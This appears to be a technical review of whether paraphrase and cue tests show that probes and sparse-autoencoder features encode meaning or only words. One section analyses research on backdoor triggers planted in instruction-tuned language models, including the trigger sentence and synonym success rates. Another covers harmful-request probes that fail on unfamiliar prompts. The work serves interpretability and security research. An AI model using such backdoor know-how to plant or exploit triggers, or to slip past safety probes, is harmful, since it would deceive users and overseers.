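A word detector can stay stable without a shared part. Suppose the model has a separate feature for each funeral word, and each feature reads only that word's own part, r_i. When "burial" replaces "funeral", the "funeral" feature falls to zero and the "burial" feature becomes active. A probe that adds up all these features gives the same output, because the second feature replaces the first one's contribution. This works even if the words' representations are unrelated (a = 0), so a low cosine similarity between a word and its replacement does not let the paraphrase test rule out a word detector.

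SAEs often produce such groups. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) describes a simple version of the process. One SAE has a parent feature with activation z and direction d. Another SAE replaces it with several child features that share the direction d, each active on a different share of the inputs. Exactly one child is active wherever the parent would be, so together they still contribute z·d. Each child looks like a narrow detector, but anything that reads the direction d gets the parent's value.

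*A is for Absorption* (2024) looks for split features by training probes limited to k SAE features. If going from one feature to two makes the probe much more accurate, the concept was probably split across both. A researcher could use the same method to find out whether a "funeral" probe depends on one feature or on a collection of word features, but not whether anything in the collection is abstract.

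Whether one feature covers a whole family also depends on the size of the SAE. In Peng and colleagues' account, an SAE with room for only one feature per family learns a mixture that is active on the whole family. With more room, it learns one feature for each member, mixed with the shared part, and none of them covers the family. With still more room, the shared feature returns and the members get their own features. They observed this pattern for prefixes that start with "a". The general "a" feature was active on 96% of "ab" cases in the smallest SAE (512 features), 24% in one with 2,048 features, and 95% in one with 131,072. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use as many active features per text as the largest ones.

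A funeral-word feature could follow the same pattern, so a researcher testing three SAEs trained on the same model would get a pass, a failure and another pass.

Labelling features from examples does not solve the problem either. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) has a language model decide whether ten texts that strongly activate a feature illustrate a concept or a surface pattern. Under its instructions, exact tokens, fixed phrases and names count as surface patterns, and a single rule must explain at least eight of the ten texts. If a feature is active on "hearse" in one text, "coffin" in another and "burial" in a third, no single token explains it, so the labeller would probably call it a concept.

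### What a pass is worth as evidence

Evidence favours whichever hypothesis made it more likely, as Hawthorne, in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, explains. For the funeral feature, the calculation is

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | context feature) / P(pass | word detector)

If a context feature passes neighbour swaps with probability 0.95 and a word detector passes them with probability 0.90, the ratio is only 1.06. A cue-free set is harder for both. A context feature might pass it with probability 0.85, because the model sometimes fails to recognise the occasion, and a word detector might pass it with probability 0.10, which makes the ratio 8.5. The table shows how each result changes a belief that starts at 50%.

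| Test | Context feature passes | Word detector passes | Probability of a context feature after a pass | After a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbour swaps | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% | 33% |
| Cue-free set | 0.85 | 0.10 | 89% | 14% |

A researcher who starts out more sceptical, at 20%, moves to 21% after the neighbour swaps and to 68% after the cue-free set.

A pass on neighbour swaps can even slightly lower the probability that a feature tracks context. With four cue words and maximum pooling, the word detector passed 99.2% of the time. If a context feature passes 95% of the time, a pass lowers the probability that the feature tracks context from 50% to 49%.

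The test probably seems persuasive because it counts strongly against a third hypothesis, a detector of the one word "funeral". Suppose a context feature, a distributed word detector and this single-word detector start out equally likely, and the single-word detector passes with probability 0.05. After a pass, the probability of the context feature rises from 33% to 50%, but that of the distributed word detector also rises, to 47%. The test nearly rules out the single-word detector but does little to distinguish between the other two.

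*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tests whether certain directions in a model represent an answer's correctness or only its style. It adds openings such as "To be precise" and "Simply put" to each answer. The choice of opening accounted for only 5.4% of the variance, and a probe trained on the original answers had an AUC of 0.926 on new questions whose answers had these openings. This is good evidence that the probe doesn't depend on how an answer opens. But every version contains the original answer word for word, so a detector of the answer's vocabulary would pass almost every time.

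*When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026) uses a language model to predict which questions in a questionnaire belong together. Questions about the same trait have more similar representations than questions about different traits, and paraphrasing preserved 83.7% of that contrast. A version that used only lexical information reproduced 82.9%, so stability under paraphrase is not strong evidence here that the representations capture meaning. The researchers conclude that wording accounts for much of the structure, but not all of it.

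The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if it would probably have exposed a flaw that was present. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies her idea to algorithms that may be predicting something other than what was intended. By this standard, neighbour swaps are a severe test for a detector of one word's own part. They are a very weak test for a distributed word detector, which they would expose only 10% of the time in the example above.

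Adding more neighbour swaps does not help much, because the swaps are not independent tests. A detector that survives the change from "funeral" to "burial" because of the shared part will survive "memorial" for the same reason. If the swaps were independent, their small ratios would multiply, and a few hundred swaps could settle the question. The gap between 0.95 and 0.90 is also smaller than the uncertainty about the true rates.

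It is more useful to compare the paraphrase with a text that keeps the words and loses the meaning. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, do this by shuffling the tokens of the original. They first express a feature's value on a new text as the share it has retained:

R = (z_new − z_base) / (z_orig − z_base)

Here z_orig is the feature's value on the original text and z_base is its value on an unrelated text. The robustness score is the median R for paraphrases minus the median R for shuffled texts. In the simple model, a feature along u has R = 1 in both cases and scores 1 − 1 = 0, while a feature that reads the whole vector for "funeral" scores 0.6 − 1 = −0.4.

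A context feature gets a clearly positive score only if the shuffling destroys the context, and shuffled text that contains "coffin", "mourners" and "cemetery" is still recognizably about a funeral. Lin and colleagues treat a negative score as proof that a feature is not abstract, which is too strict for topics that a few words reveal. A positive score isn't conclusive either, because a detector of the phrase "passed away" would get one if the paraphraser kept the phrase and the shuffling broke it up.

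### Why a failure needs checking

A failure is evidence of a word detector only if the new text still describes a funeral and the model recognised it as one. Philosophers call these premises auxiliary hypotheses. When a prediction fails, one of them may be false instead of the hypothesis under test.

Automatic rewordings often change the meaning of a text. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) examines programs that try to fool text classifiers by replacing words with supposed synonyms. For the word "on", one method based on counter-fitted word vectors produced "Circa", "Dated" and "Days", while one based on the language model BERT produced "completed" and "contested". Other candidates had the wrong sense or were antonyms. If such a program changes "funeral" to "wedding", a feature that detects context should switch off.

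Suppose half the texts in the cue-free set are so vague that the model does not recognise a funeral, and on those texts a context feature is active no more often than a word detector. The context feature's chance of passing then drops from 0.85 to 0.475. After a failure, the probability of a context feature is now 37%, compared with 14% when every text was clear. After a pass, it is still 83%. Vague texts therefore make a failure much weaker evidence and a pass only slightly weaker evidence, as long as they contain no cue words. With neighbour swaps, a pass was weak evidence to begin with.

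An SAE feature can also fail because of absorption, where a more specific feature takes over part of a general feature's direction. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with "s" that does not activate on "short" because a more specific feature for that word is active. Similarly, a feature for solemn occasions might not activate on texts with "burial" because a "burial" feature has absorbed it there. A linear probe for the same concept can reveal this. If the probe's output is high while the general feature is inactive, and another active feature points in a similar direction to the probe, absorption is the likely cause.

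*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) proposes a rule for a related problem, whether a model's explanation of its own answer depends on a cue in the prompt. A positive result counts only if it survives a control, and even then it is necessary but not sufficient. A negative result means only "not established", because the test covered one intervention at one place in the model. The rule for negative results carries over well to paraphrase tests. If a feature fails such a test, the researcher can say that it did not follow the context in these texts at this layer. To call it a word detector, the researcher must also show that people still read the texts as funerals and that the model did too, for instance by asking it what the occasion is.

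### Where the simple model stops

In the model, a cosine similarity of 0.6 between funeral words reflects something specific that they share. In practice, part of that similarity may come from a large component that even unrelated words share. A feature along that component would be active on every text. Researchers should therefore subtract the average activation before they estimate a.

The words' own parts are not exactly at right angles either. In *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality*, Jiang, Aragam and Veitch (2023) studied what remains of a word's vector after they remove what it shares with certain other words. They removed the directions for "purple" and "vegetable" from the text vectors of CLIP, a model that links images and text. What was left of "eggplant" then had a low average similarity to what was left of randomly chosen words. But they don't expect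 exact right angles in practice, because there are many more words than dimensions, and they define independence by the average. With real vectors, a swap would change a feature along u slightly, by an amount that differs from word to word.

The most important simplification is treating h_i as dependent only on the word. In a real language model, attention also adds information from the text before it. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that this information is compressed and filtered, so pooling over many tokens can recover signals that no single position retains.

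Lin and colleagues measured how far back features reach by calculating how strongly each earlier position influences a feature's value and expressing the spread as an entropy in bits. A feature for the name "Robert" depended almost entirely on one token, while a feature for expressions of uncertainty had an entropy of 5.0 bits, equivalent to an even spread over 32 tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, the average reach grew with depth until about the middle layers and then levelled off.

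A wide reach makes a context feature possible but does not prove that there is one, because a feature that adds up funeral words across a paragraph would also have a wide reach.

The surrounding text can also contribute to a feature's value, which the simple model leaves out. Suppose the language model represents the occasion along a direction v, at right angles to u, and writes it at every token once it has recognised a funeral. A feature with w = 0.8u + 0.6v would respond to both the word and the occasion. On a text where the word contributes 0.775 along u and the occasion 0.5 along v, its value is 0.62 + 0.30 = 0.92. The value stays at 0.92 after a neighbour swap but falls to 0.30, about a third of the original, on a cue-free text where the model still recognises the funeral. A threshold of 0.5 would class this feature as a word detector, and a threshold of 0.2 would class it as a context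 feature. The share of the value that remains is more informative than either label.

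## Have known word detectors passed tests with new words?

So far, the argument that a word detector can survive rewording has relied on a simple model with made-up numbers. A more direct check needs a rule that researchers had good reason to think depended on words before they tested it, and two lines of work provide one. In the first, researchers planted a trigger phrase in a language model and then varied the phrase. In the second, classifiers meant to recognise categories turned out to have learned which words usually name them.

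### A planted phrase and its synonyms

A backdoor is a hidden rule that someone plants in a model during training so that a particular trigger in the input produces a response they chose. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, mostly studied FLAN-T5-small, which has 80 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) to label reviews as positive or negative. In one version, the trigger was "Give your honest opinion." When this sentence followed a negative review, the model labeled the review positive.

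The training data contained only this wording of the trigger, so the model was not trained to respond to other wordings. Raghuram and colleagues then replaced "honest" with near-synonyms. The table shows the percentage of negative reviews that the model classified as positive. The datasets are SST2 (short film reviews), IMDB (long film reviews), Yelp (restaurant reviews) and Amazon (product reviews).

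| Sentence after the review | SST2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give your honest opinion. | 100 | 100 | 99.98 | 99.99 |
| Give your truthful opinion. | 99.67 | 96.42 | 93.56 | 93.35 |
| Give your sincere opinion. | 99.78 | 95.74 | 96.65 | 95.78 |
| Give your candid opinion. | 95.61 | 74.09 | 66.70 | 67.17 |
| Give your opinion. | 64.47 | 24.15 | 17.75 | 21.95 |
| Give your honest opinion. (model without the backdoor) | 16.45 | 6.98 | 4.54 | 6.30 |

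The SST2 column is the least informative, although its results look the most impressive. Without an adjective, the sentence still worked on 64% of the SST2 reviews, so the three unchanged words produced much of the effect and a synonym was unlikely to fail. On the other three sets, deleting the adjective lowered the figure to between 18% and 24%, so the synonyms clearly contributed something there. On Yelp, "truthful" recovered 92% of the drop caused by the deletion, "sincere" 96% and "candid" 60%.

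Any adjective might have had the same effect, though, because deleting "honest" also changes the structure of the sentence. Perhaps the model only needed some word between "your" and "opinion". Raghuram and colleagues' synonym tests do not include a control with an unrelated adjective, such as "Give your brief opinion." If that sentence scored about as low as the one without an adjective, the synonyms must have worked because they resemble "honest". If it scored above 90%, the experiment would provide no evidence about synonyms.

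A second backdoor trigger, "tell me seriously", was tested in a model fine-tuned on SST2. The original phrase worked on 99.23% of negative SST2 reviews, "tell me earnestly" on 97.48% and "tell me sincerely" on 90.68%. "Tell me solemnly" worked on only 16.34%, not far above the 9.87% for a model without the backdoor. The paper's text lists all three substitutes as successes, but its own result for "solemnly" contradicts that. "Solemnly" is an adverb in the same position as "seriously", so "tell me" plus any adverb was not enough for this trigger. "Seriously" alone wasn't enough either, working on only 20.94%.

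So the replacement had to resemble "seriously" in some way that affected the model's behaviour, and the resemblance a human reader would notice between "solemnly" and "seriously" was not enough. Raghuram and colleagues take the high success rates as a sign that the model represents the synonyms similarly. That is plausible, but they infer the similarity from the same behaviour that the similarity is meant to explain. Their case would be much stronger if measured cosine similarities put "earnestly" closest to "seriously" and "solemnly" furthest away.

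### Did the model learn words or a request?

One objection is that, although the researchers know what they planted, the model may have learned something broader than a word detector, such as a response to any request for frankness. In that case, "truthful" and "sincere" worked because they preserve the request.

The results for partial phrases are evidence against the model responding to the request for frankness. "Honest opinion" is still such a request, yet it worked on only 33% to 39% of reviews outside SST2. "Give your honest", which is hardly a request, worked on 47% to 56%. In a similar model fine-tuned on different reviews, "honest" alone worked on 52% of SST2 reviews and "opinion" alone on 10%. This looks more like a sum over words, in which each word contributes something and a near-synonym contributes almost as much as the original. A request without the cue words, such as "Don't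 spare my feelings", would be a better test, because it should work if the model responds to requests for frankness but not if it sums over words.

The measurement is also only a yes-or-no label, so what the model computes internally could fall a long way before the label changes, as with a threshold on a feature's value. Results about a response also may not apply to a feature. *LLM Forensics* (2026) planted harmless triggers and found SAE features that detected them almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the response.

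More recent work on larger models also finds that a trigger can have substitutes. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) found that alternative trigger words also produced the planted behaviour in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They conclude that backdoors are "not mere surface-level mappings" but lie in deeper representations.

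This repeats the inference from paraphrase invariance and has the same gap. The alternatives came from rules that split text by syllables or by number of characters, so they were not chosen for their meaning. If they share letters or tokens with the original trigger, a detector of surface form could respond to them as well.

### Lexical memorisation

The second case is about a decade old and uses fixed word vectors. A hypernym is a word for a broader category, as "animal" is for "dog". In hypernym detection, a classifier receives the vectors of two words, x and y, and predicts whether x is a kind of y.

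Omer Levy and colleagues argued in 2015 that such classifiers mostly learn something simpler, which they called lexical memorisation. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan (2016) give an example in *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*. If the training set contains (dog, animal), (cat, animal) and (cow, animal), all marked as correct, the classifier can learn that "animal" is usually the right answer. It will then accept any new pair that ends in "animal", whatever the first word is.

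For the most common kind of classifier, the arithmetic makes this hard to avoid. A linear classifier that receives the two vectors side by side computes

score(x, y) = w₁·x + w₂·y + b

and accepts the pair if the score is above zero. One term depends only on x and the other only on y, so no term compares the two words. It follows that

score(rifle, weapon) + score(salmon, animal) = score(rifle, animal) + score(salmon, weapon)

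because both sides add up the same four terms and 2b. If the classifier accepts both correct pairs, the left side is positive. The right side must then be positive too, so the classifier also accepts at least one of the two absurd pairs.

In *Hypernyms under Siege*, Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg (2016) took correct pairs from a standard dataset and exchanged the category words, which gave 139 false pairs such as (rifle, animal) and (salmon, weapon). Their best classifier accepted 121 of them. Its average precision, which is high when correct pairs come first in the ranking, fell from 0.995 to 0.575 over the top 100 pairs. The score of a measure that compares the two words' contexts directly, without training on labelled pairs, rose from 0.818 to 0.882.

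*HyperLex* (Vulić, Gerz and colleagues, 2016) shows the same behavior in models that predict a degree of membership from 0 to 10. People rated "plant" as a kind of "animal" at 0.13, while two regression models gave it 6.95 and 7.39. The models gave "mammal" as a kind of "animal" 7.14 and 7.43. They scored the two pairs almost the same because the second word was "animal" in both.

### What a vocabulary split changes

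Levy and colleagues proposed a remedy, the vocabulary split (or lexical split), in which no word appears in both the training set and the test set. A classifier that has only memorised "animal" gets no help from it on test pairs that end in other words. The split requires discarding every pair with one word on each side, which shrank Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan's dataset from 70,679 pairs to 28,295, and its training set from 49,475 to 20,335.

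They compared an ordinary random split with a vocabulary split. The table gives F1 scores.

| Method | Random split | Vocabulary split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best classifier on word vectors | 0.746 | 0.637 |
| Network that reads the phrases linking the two words in text | 0.761 | 0.660 |
| Both combined | 0.901 | 0.700 |
| SLQS, a measure of how general each word's contexts are | 0.589 | 0.464 |

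The size of a method's loss on the split test set is weak evidence of how much it had memorised. The word-vector classifier lost 0.109, as one would expect if it had memorised words, but SLQS lost 0.125 and has no trained classifier that could memorise anything. Only its settings, such as the threshold for accepting a pair, were tuned on other data. The pairs in the split test set were probably harder, or the settings fitted them less well.

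The combined method's performance fell the most, which Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan attribute to over-generalisation. With the random split, the network learned specific patterns such as "X is Y published", which suits magazines. With the vocabulary split, it learned only "X is Y", which also matches "chocolate is a big problem".

*Hypernyms under Siege*, by contrast, reports that performance "did not decrease dramatically" when the researchers split the vocabulary of their datasets, but it gives no scores for the split. It suggests that Levy and colleagues found large falls because their training sets were too small. Levy and colleagues discarded about half of the pairs and divided the rest equally, which left about 25% of all pairs for training. The later study discarded about 30% and trained on roughly 90% of the remainder, or about 63% of all pairs.

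Training size can't be the whole explanation. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan still had 20,335 training pairs after their split, more than any of the four datasets in *Hypernyms under Siege* could have supplied, yet their scores fell clearly. The choice of measure may also matter, because average precision over the top 100 pairs can stay high while a classifier gets worse on lower-ranked pairs, whereas F1 is computed over the whole test set.

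On HyperLex, when the training and test sets shared no words, almost all of Vulić and colleagues' ordinary regression models, and many of those with a penalty against overfitting, failed to beat the plain cosine similarity of the two words in each pair.

### How a detector carries over to unseen words

A classifier that does well after a vocabulary split has not just memorised a list of words. Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg suggest that it might instead have learned that certain regions of the vector space contain typical category words. In their example, "device" was in the training set and "appliance" in the test set. The two words have similar vectors, so a classifier that has learned to accept "device" will tend to accept "appliance" too, even though it has learned nothing about whether a toaster is an appliance.

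The simple model from the previous section shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a probe's direction is the average of the vectors of n cue words, any two of which have cosine similarity c. On an unseen word from the same family, the probe keeps this fraction of its value on the training words:

c / (c + (1 − c)/n)

| Cue words in training | c = 0.6 | c = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 30% |
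| 3 | 82% | 56% |
| 10 | 94% | 81% |
| 30 | 98% | 93% |

Averaging over more words cancels out what is specific to each one and leaves what they share. As its training vocabulary grows, the probe therefore transfers better to unseen similar words, even when the similarity is only moderate, but it is still a word detector. *Hypernyms under Siege* proposes that a larger training set makes a vocabulary split less harmful. If so, this averaging could be the reason. In that case, a small drop in performance under the split would not be evidence that the classifier had learned the relation.

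The planted trigger resembles the case in the first row. The model had seen only one adjective or adverb in that position, so success depended heavily on how close the replacement was to that word. "Candid" and "solemnly" did worse than the other replacements.

The idea that these classifiers rely on regions is still a hypothesis. The test with exchanged category words supports the idea that they ignore the relation, but it used the ordinary split, so the classifiers had already seen words like "animal" in training. Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015), in *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, come closer to combining the two conditions. They trained classifiers for nine relations, including hypernymy, on the difference between the two words' vectors. They split the vocabulary between training and test, then added random word pairs to the test set.

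Precision, the share of accepted pairs that are correct, fell quickly as the number of random pairs grew. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since each extra wrong pair is another one a classifier could accept. But precision fell only a little on the same test for a second set of classifiers, whose training also included reversed pairs and pairs whose second word came from a different example of the same relation, all marked as wrong. The vocabulary split had evidently not forced the first set to learn the relations. The mismatched pairs made the second set far more selective, but also made it miss many more of the correct pairs.

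The same can happen with the funeral feature. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on texts with "funeral", "burial" and "coffin", and tests it on texts with "memorial", "interment" and "casket". No cue word appears in both sets, but if the similarity within the family is 0.6, a probe that has learned nothing about occasions still keeps 82% of its value. How strict the test is depends on how far the test words are from all the training words. *RankAlign* (2025), a paper on the gap between the answers language models generate and those they accept as valid, also checked in a hypernymy experiment that the held-out category words had little overlap in meaning with those in training.

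## What have cue tests found in probes and features of language models?

In studies of planted triggers and hypernym classifiers, researchers suspected word cues before they ran any tests. When researchers find a feature in an ordinary language model, they usually expect it to represent a topic rather than a word cue, and they use a paraphrase test to confirm this.

### Personality features after rewording

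Zhang and colleagues looked for SAE features of personality in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained further. For each of five traits, such as agreeableness and extraversion, a language model wrote 500 pairs of sentences. Both sentences in a pair begin with the same situation, such as a friend's break-up, but one continues with the reaction of a person high in the trait and the other with the reaction of a person low in it. A feature qualified if the numbers of high-trait and low-trait sentences it was active on differed by more than 80, and if it was active on more than a fifth of the sentences of at least one kind.

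A second language model then reworded all the pairs, and one chosen feature per trait still met both thresholds. Zhang and colleagues took this result to confirm "semantic depth".

The rewording instruction was to keep the meaning, preserve the contrast between high and low, and write concisely and naturally. It did not ban trait words, and it included a description of the trait for reference, which may have made the model more likely to use those words.

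In the sample pair, the paraphraser changed "warm, empathetic support" to "gentle, understanding encouragement" and "kindness" to "compassion". "Compassion" and "encouragement" are among the 20 tokens that most often activated the agreeableness feature on the original sentences, along with "gently", "empathy", "warm" and "supportive". So the paraphraser replaced some cue words with others from the same list.

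The table shows how many of 500 sentences activated each feature. The first column is an estimate from the percentages in Zhang and colleagues' token analysis.

| Trait | Original, high in trait | Reworded, high in trait | Reworded, low in trait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeableness | 202 | 224 | 64 |
| Conscientiousness | 347 | 349 | 20 |
| Extraversion | 429 | 446 | 148 |
| Neuroticism | 322 | 252 | 101 |
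| Openness | 234 | 208 | 113 |

Three features were active at least as often as before, while the neuroticism feature was active on about a fifth fewer sentences and the openness feature on about a tenth fewer. The features therefore do not depend on the exact original sentences, but this does not establish that they represent traits. A distributed word detector could also have passed, especially because Zhang and colleagues used maximum pooling and counted any value above zero as active. The thresholds were also lenient, since the extraversion feature's difference could have shrunk from 298 to 81 without changing the result.

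The conscientiousness feature is the hardest to explain as a simple word detector. On the original sentences, a full stop was among the three tokens that activated it most strongly in 346 of 347 cases. It can't just be detecting full stops, because the low-trait sentences presumably have them too, and it was active on only 20 of those after rewording. It probably responds to information that attention has carried to the end of the sentence. That information could be a judgement about the person's character or a count of words like "meticulously" and "organize", and the rewording does not distinguish between the two.

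Zhang and colleagues could learn more from the same data by checking whether a feature is still active on the reworded sentences that contain none of its cue words.

They also found that strengthening the extraversion feature raised the share of extraverted answers on a personality questionnaire from 0.45 to 0.66, and reversing it lowered the share to 0.40. This shows that the feature affects the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show what activates the feature. A feature can also distinguish high-trait from low-trait sentences without having much effect on behaviour. Another conscientiousness feature was active on 88% of high-trait sentences and 10% of low-trait ones, yet changing its value hardly affected the model's answers.

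### Why an SAE might prefer the cue

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether sparse autoencoder (SAE) features labelled as reasoning features respond to reasoning or only to particular words. Earlier studies had compared models' step-by-step reasoning with other texts and treated the SAE features that differed most as reasoning features. But step-by-step reasoning also contains more words like "wait", "but" and "let", so a detector of those words would stand out in that comparison too.

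Ma and colleagues first give a mathematical reason to expect this. They write the activation on a reasoning text as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is a fixed direction for the cue and g is everything else about the reasoning. The vector g varies from text to text, since the same reasoning can take many forms, and it is spread at random over k − 1 other directions. On average, its squared length is 1.

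An SAE is trained to reconstruct h with a penalty of λ per unit of feature activation. If its directions are all at right angles to each other, the best solution shrinks every component by λ/2 and sets any component smaller than λ/2 to zero.

If a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4, the cue is a single component of size 1, which shrinks to 0.8, so the SAE keeps 64% of its squared length. If the rest is spread over 100 directions, its components are typically of size 0.1. Most are below the cut-off of 0.2, and the SAE keeps only about 1.2% of their total squared length. With 25 directions, it would keep 15%. By the theorem, the share of the rest that the SAE keeps falls exponentially as the number of directions grows. A similar result holds for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest components.

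The cue dominates here because it is concentrated in one direction, even though it is no larger than the rest. The same could happen with funerals if most funeral texts share some vocabulary but the occasion itself takes a different form in each.

However, the theoretical model assumes that only the cue, and nothing else about reasoning, has a fixed direction. If a language model represented "this is a funeral" along one fixed direction, an SAE could keep that direction as easily as the direction for funeral words. A cue test is supposed to find out whether such a direction exists. The theorem cannot settle this because it assumes that none does. Ma and colleagues describe the theory's value as motivational.

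### Inserting a few words

Their experiments compared two collections of reasoning texts, one about mathematics and one about general questions, with ordinary text from the web and other sources. For each combination of model, layer and reasoning collection, they selected the 100 SAE features whose activation differed most between reasoning and ordinary text.

They then found the tokens on which each feature was most active and inserted some of them into ordinary 64-token passages. They tried eight insertion methods, such as placing three tokens at the start, scattering them through the passage or inserting pairs of adjacent tokens. They measured the effect size as Cohen's d, the difference between the feature's average values with and without the insertion, divided by the standard deviation. They classified each feature using the method that had the largest effect on it. The counts below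 are totals across the 14 combinations in the main experiments.

| Class | Effect size d | Candidate features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 614 (44%) |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 167 (12%) |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 255 (18%) |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 364 (26%) |

The share of features in the first three classes ranged from 45% to 90% across combinations. But it was 43% in two of the combinations Ma and colleagues tested with older Gemma 2 models, and most of the features that responded there did so only weakly.

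Choosing the best of eight methods biases the effect size upward, but this probably matters little. With 500 passages in each group, the standard error of d is about 0.06, so a feature that did not respond to the inserted words would rarely reach a d of 0.2, even with the best of the eight methods.

It is less clear how much of a feature's normal activity the words explain. In the combination with the fewest responsive features, the median value was 26 on ordinary text, 69 after the insertion and 144 on real reasoning, so the insertion closed only about a third of the gap. The averages were 417, 550 and 558, which would mean it closed almost the whole gap, but a few very active features dominate the averages.

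A feature that responds to inserted words may also detect something else. The mixed feature from the simple model would count as token-driven under this test, even though it responded to both funeral words and the occasion.

A feature labeled "context-dependent" may still be a word detector. The label only means that inserting a few tokens was not enough to activate it, and a detector that needs many cue words close together would get the same label.

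### Searching for a paraphrase that silences a feature

For this reason, Ma and colleagues tested the context-dependent features further, taking at most 20 from each combination. They gave the language model Gemini 3 Pro a feature's strongest tokens and some texts that activated the feature, and asked it to guess what the feature detects. In each round, Gemini then wrote ten counterexamples, of which five were texts that contain no reasoning but should activate the feature, and five were paraphrases of reasoning texts that should not activate it.

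The researchers ran every text through the model under study. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if the feature's value exceeded half of its maximum on the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the value stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ended after three false positives and three false negatives, or after ten rounds. Gemini then gave a verdict based on all the evidence.

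It classified none of the 248 features as genuine reasoning features, and it did so with high confidence for 236 of them. The result was the same for 117 features from three other models.

Some of the features turned out to detect a fixed phrase. One was active on "First, I need to", and just as active when the sentence went on to describe wiping a table. It was inactive when Gemini reworded a sum about stamps to remove the phrase but keep every step of the calculation.

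Another feature, closer to the funeral case, responded to a family of formal words for organising a task, such as "break down", "categorize" and "thoroughly". It was active on a description of a safety manual, but not on a paraphrase about splitting "the big task into smaller bits". Paraphrases that kept to formal vocabulary would not have revealed this dependence on wording.

Searching for such a paraphrase is a much harder test than collecting ordinary ones. The claim that a feature represents a meaning covers every way of expressing it, including unusual ones, while ordinary paraphrases tend to stay close to the usual vocabulary. In the earlier example with four cue words, the word detector still fired on 99.2% of rewordings. With fifty independent rewordings of that kind, the chance that it misses at least one is only about a third, and the chance that it misses at least three is below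 1%. A search guided by the feature's strongest tokens can remove them all at once.

If a determined search finds no paraphrase that stops a feature from activating, that is far better evidence for a context feature than any number of ordinary paraphrases on which it still activates.

### How much the zero means

A successful search is harder to interpret, because no feature is perfect. If a real context feature misses 15% of cue-free texts, as in the earlier example, it has about a 99% chance of missing at least three in 50 attempts. A long enough search will therefore find false negatives for nearly any feature, and requiring three false positives is only a partial safeguard.

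The speed of the searches is more convincing than the final count. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 features, and 75% of these needed at most two rounds, or ten attempts of each kind. A feature that missed 15% of texts would have only an 18% chance of failing at least three times in ten attempts. Most of these features evidently failed much more often than 15% of the time, at least on texts that Gemini had designed to defeat them.

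Another weakness is that Gemini proposed what each feature detects, wrote the texts, labeled which of them contained reasoning and gave the verdict. The activation thresholds are objective, but the labels depend on Gemini's judgment, and some are doubtful. For example, one supposed false positive describes someone looking for pre-drilled holes to work out which board of a bookshelf goes at the bottom, which most people would call reasoning.

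Some false negatives have the opposite problem. The original of one plans how to approach the ethics of AI step by step, while the paraphrase simply asserts that the risks are greatest during data collection. A real reasoning feature should be silent on the second text. (The paraphrase of the stamp sum is a much fairer test, because the steps are still there.)

Ma and colleagues report no control showing that their procedure can recognise a genuine feature. They could have run it on a feature whose dependence on context is well understood, such as one for text in a particular language. If Gemini had accepted that feature, the result of zero would be strong evidence. Without such a control, a procedure that rejects everything would have produced the same result.

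The criteria are also deliberately strict. A genuine reasoning feature must respond reliably to reasoning, not respond to text that only sounds like reasoning, and remain stable when the style changes. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out features that combine a cue with some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning that is spread over many features or represented nonlinearly.

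The conclusion is also limited because all the candidates came from the comparison that the study criticises, and every text was at most 64 tokens long. The first 64 tokens of a long chain of reasoning are often mostly introduction, which may explain why so many features responded to openings like "First, I need to".

The study is therefore good evidence that features chosen by this kind of comparison are often cue detectors, but much weaker evidence that SAEs contain no reasoning features. For the funeral feature, this suggests searching for texts that use funeral words without describing a funeral, or describe a funeral without using those words, and having people check that the texts do so.

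### Probes for harmful requests

Probes can rely on cues other than words. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined probes trained to recognise harmful requests from a language model's activation at the last token. The training data combined a collection of harmful prompts with a separate collection of ordinary ones.

The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections, but did far worse on harmful prompts from two other collections, HarmBench and AdvBench. The best probe recognised 43% of the AdvBench prompts, and one recognised none of the HarmBench prompts. A probe that had found a general representation of harm should have done much better.

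Wang and colleagues then trained lexical baselines, naive Bayes classifiers that use only how often each word or short sequence of words occurs. Their accuracy on the familiar collections ranged from 84% to 100%, and most exceeded 95%. Words alone are nearly enough to predict the label in these collections, so a probe's high accuracy on them is no evidence that it detects anything more than words. But the comparison does not show that the probes use the same cues as the baselines, because two classifiers can agree on nearly every prompt for different reasons.

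Short character sequences may be a better surface cue than whole words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained several text-only classifiers alongside its probes for unsafe prompts. The best of these classifiers used sequences of three to five characters.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, the layer probed made little difference. Probes at a model's first layer were already 94% to 98% accurate on familiar data, although the last token has little chance by then to gather information from the rest of the prompt. At the middle or last layer, accuracy on familiar data rose to nearly 100%, but accuracy on unfamiliar harmful prompts stayed below 50%.

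### Templates or words

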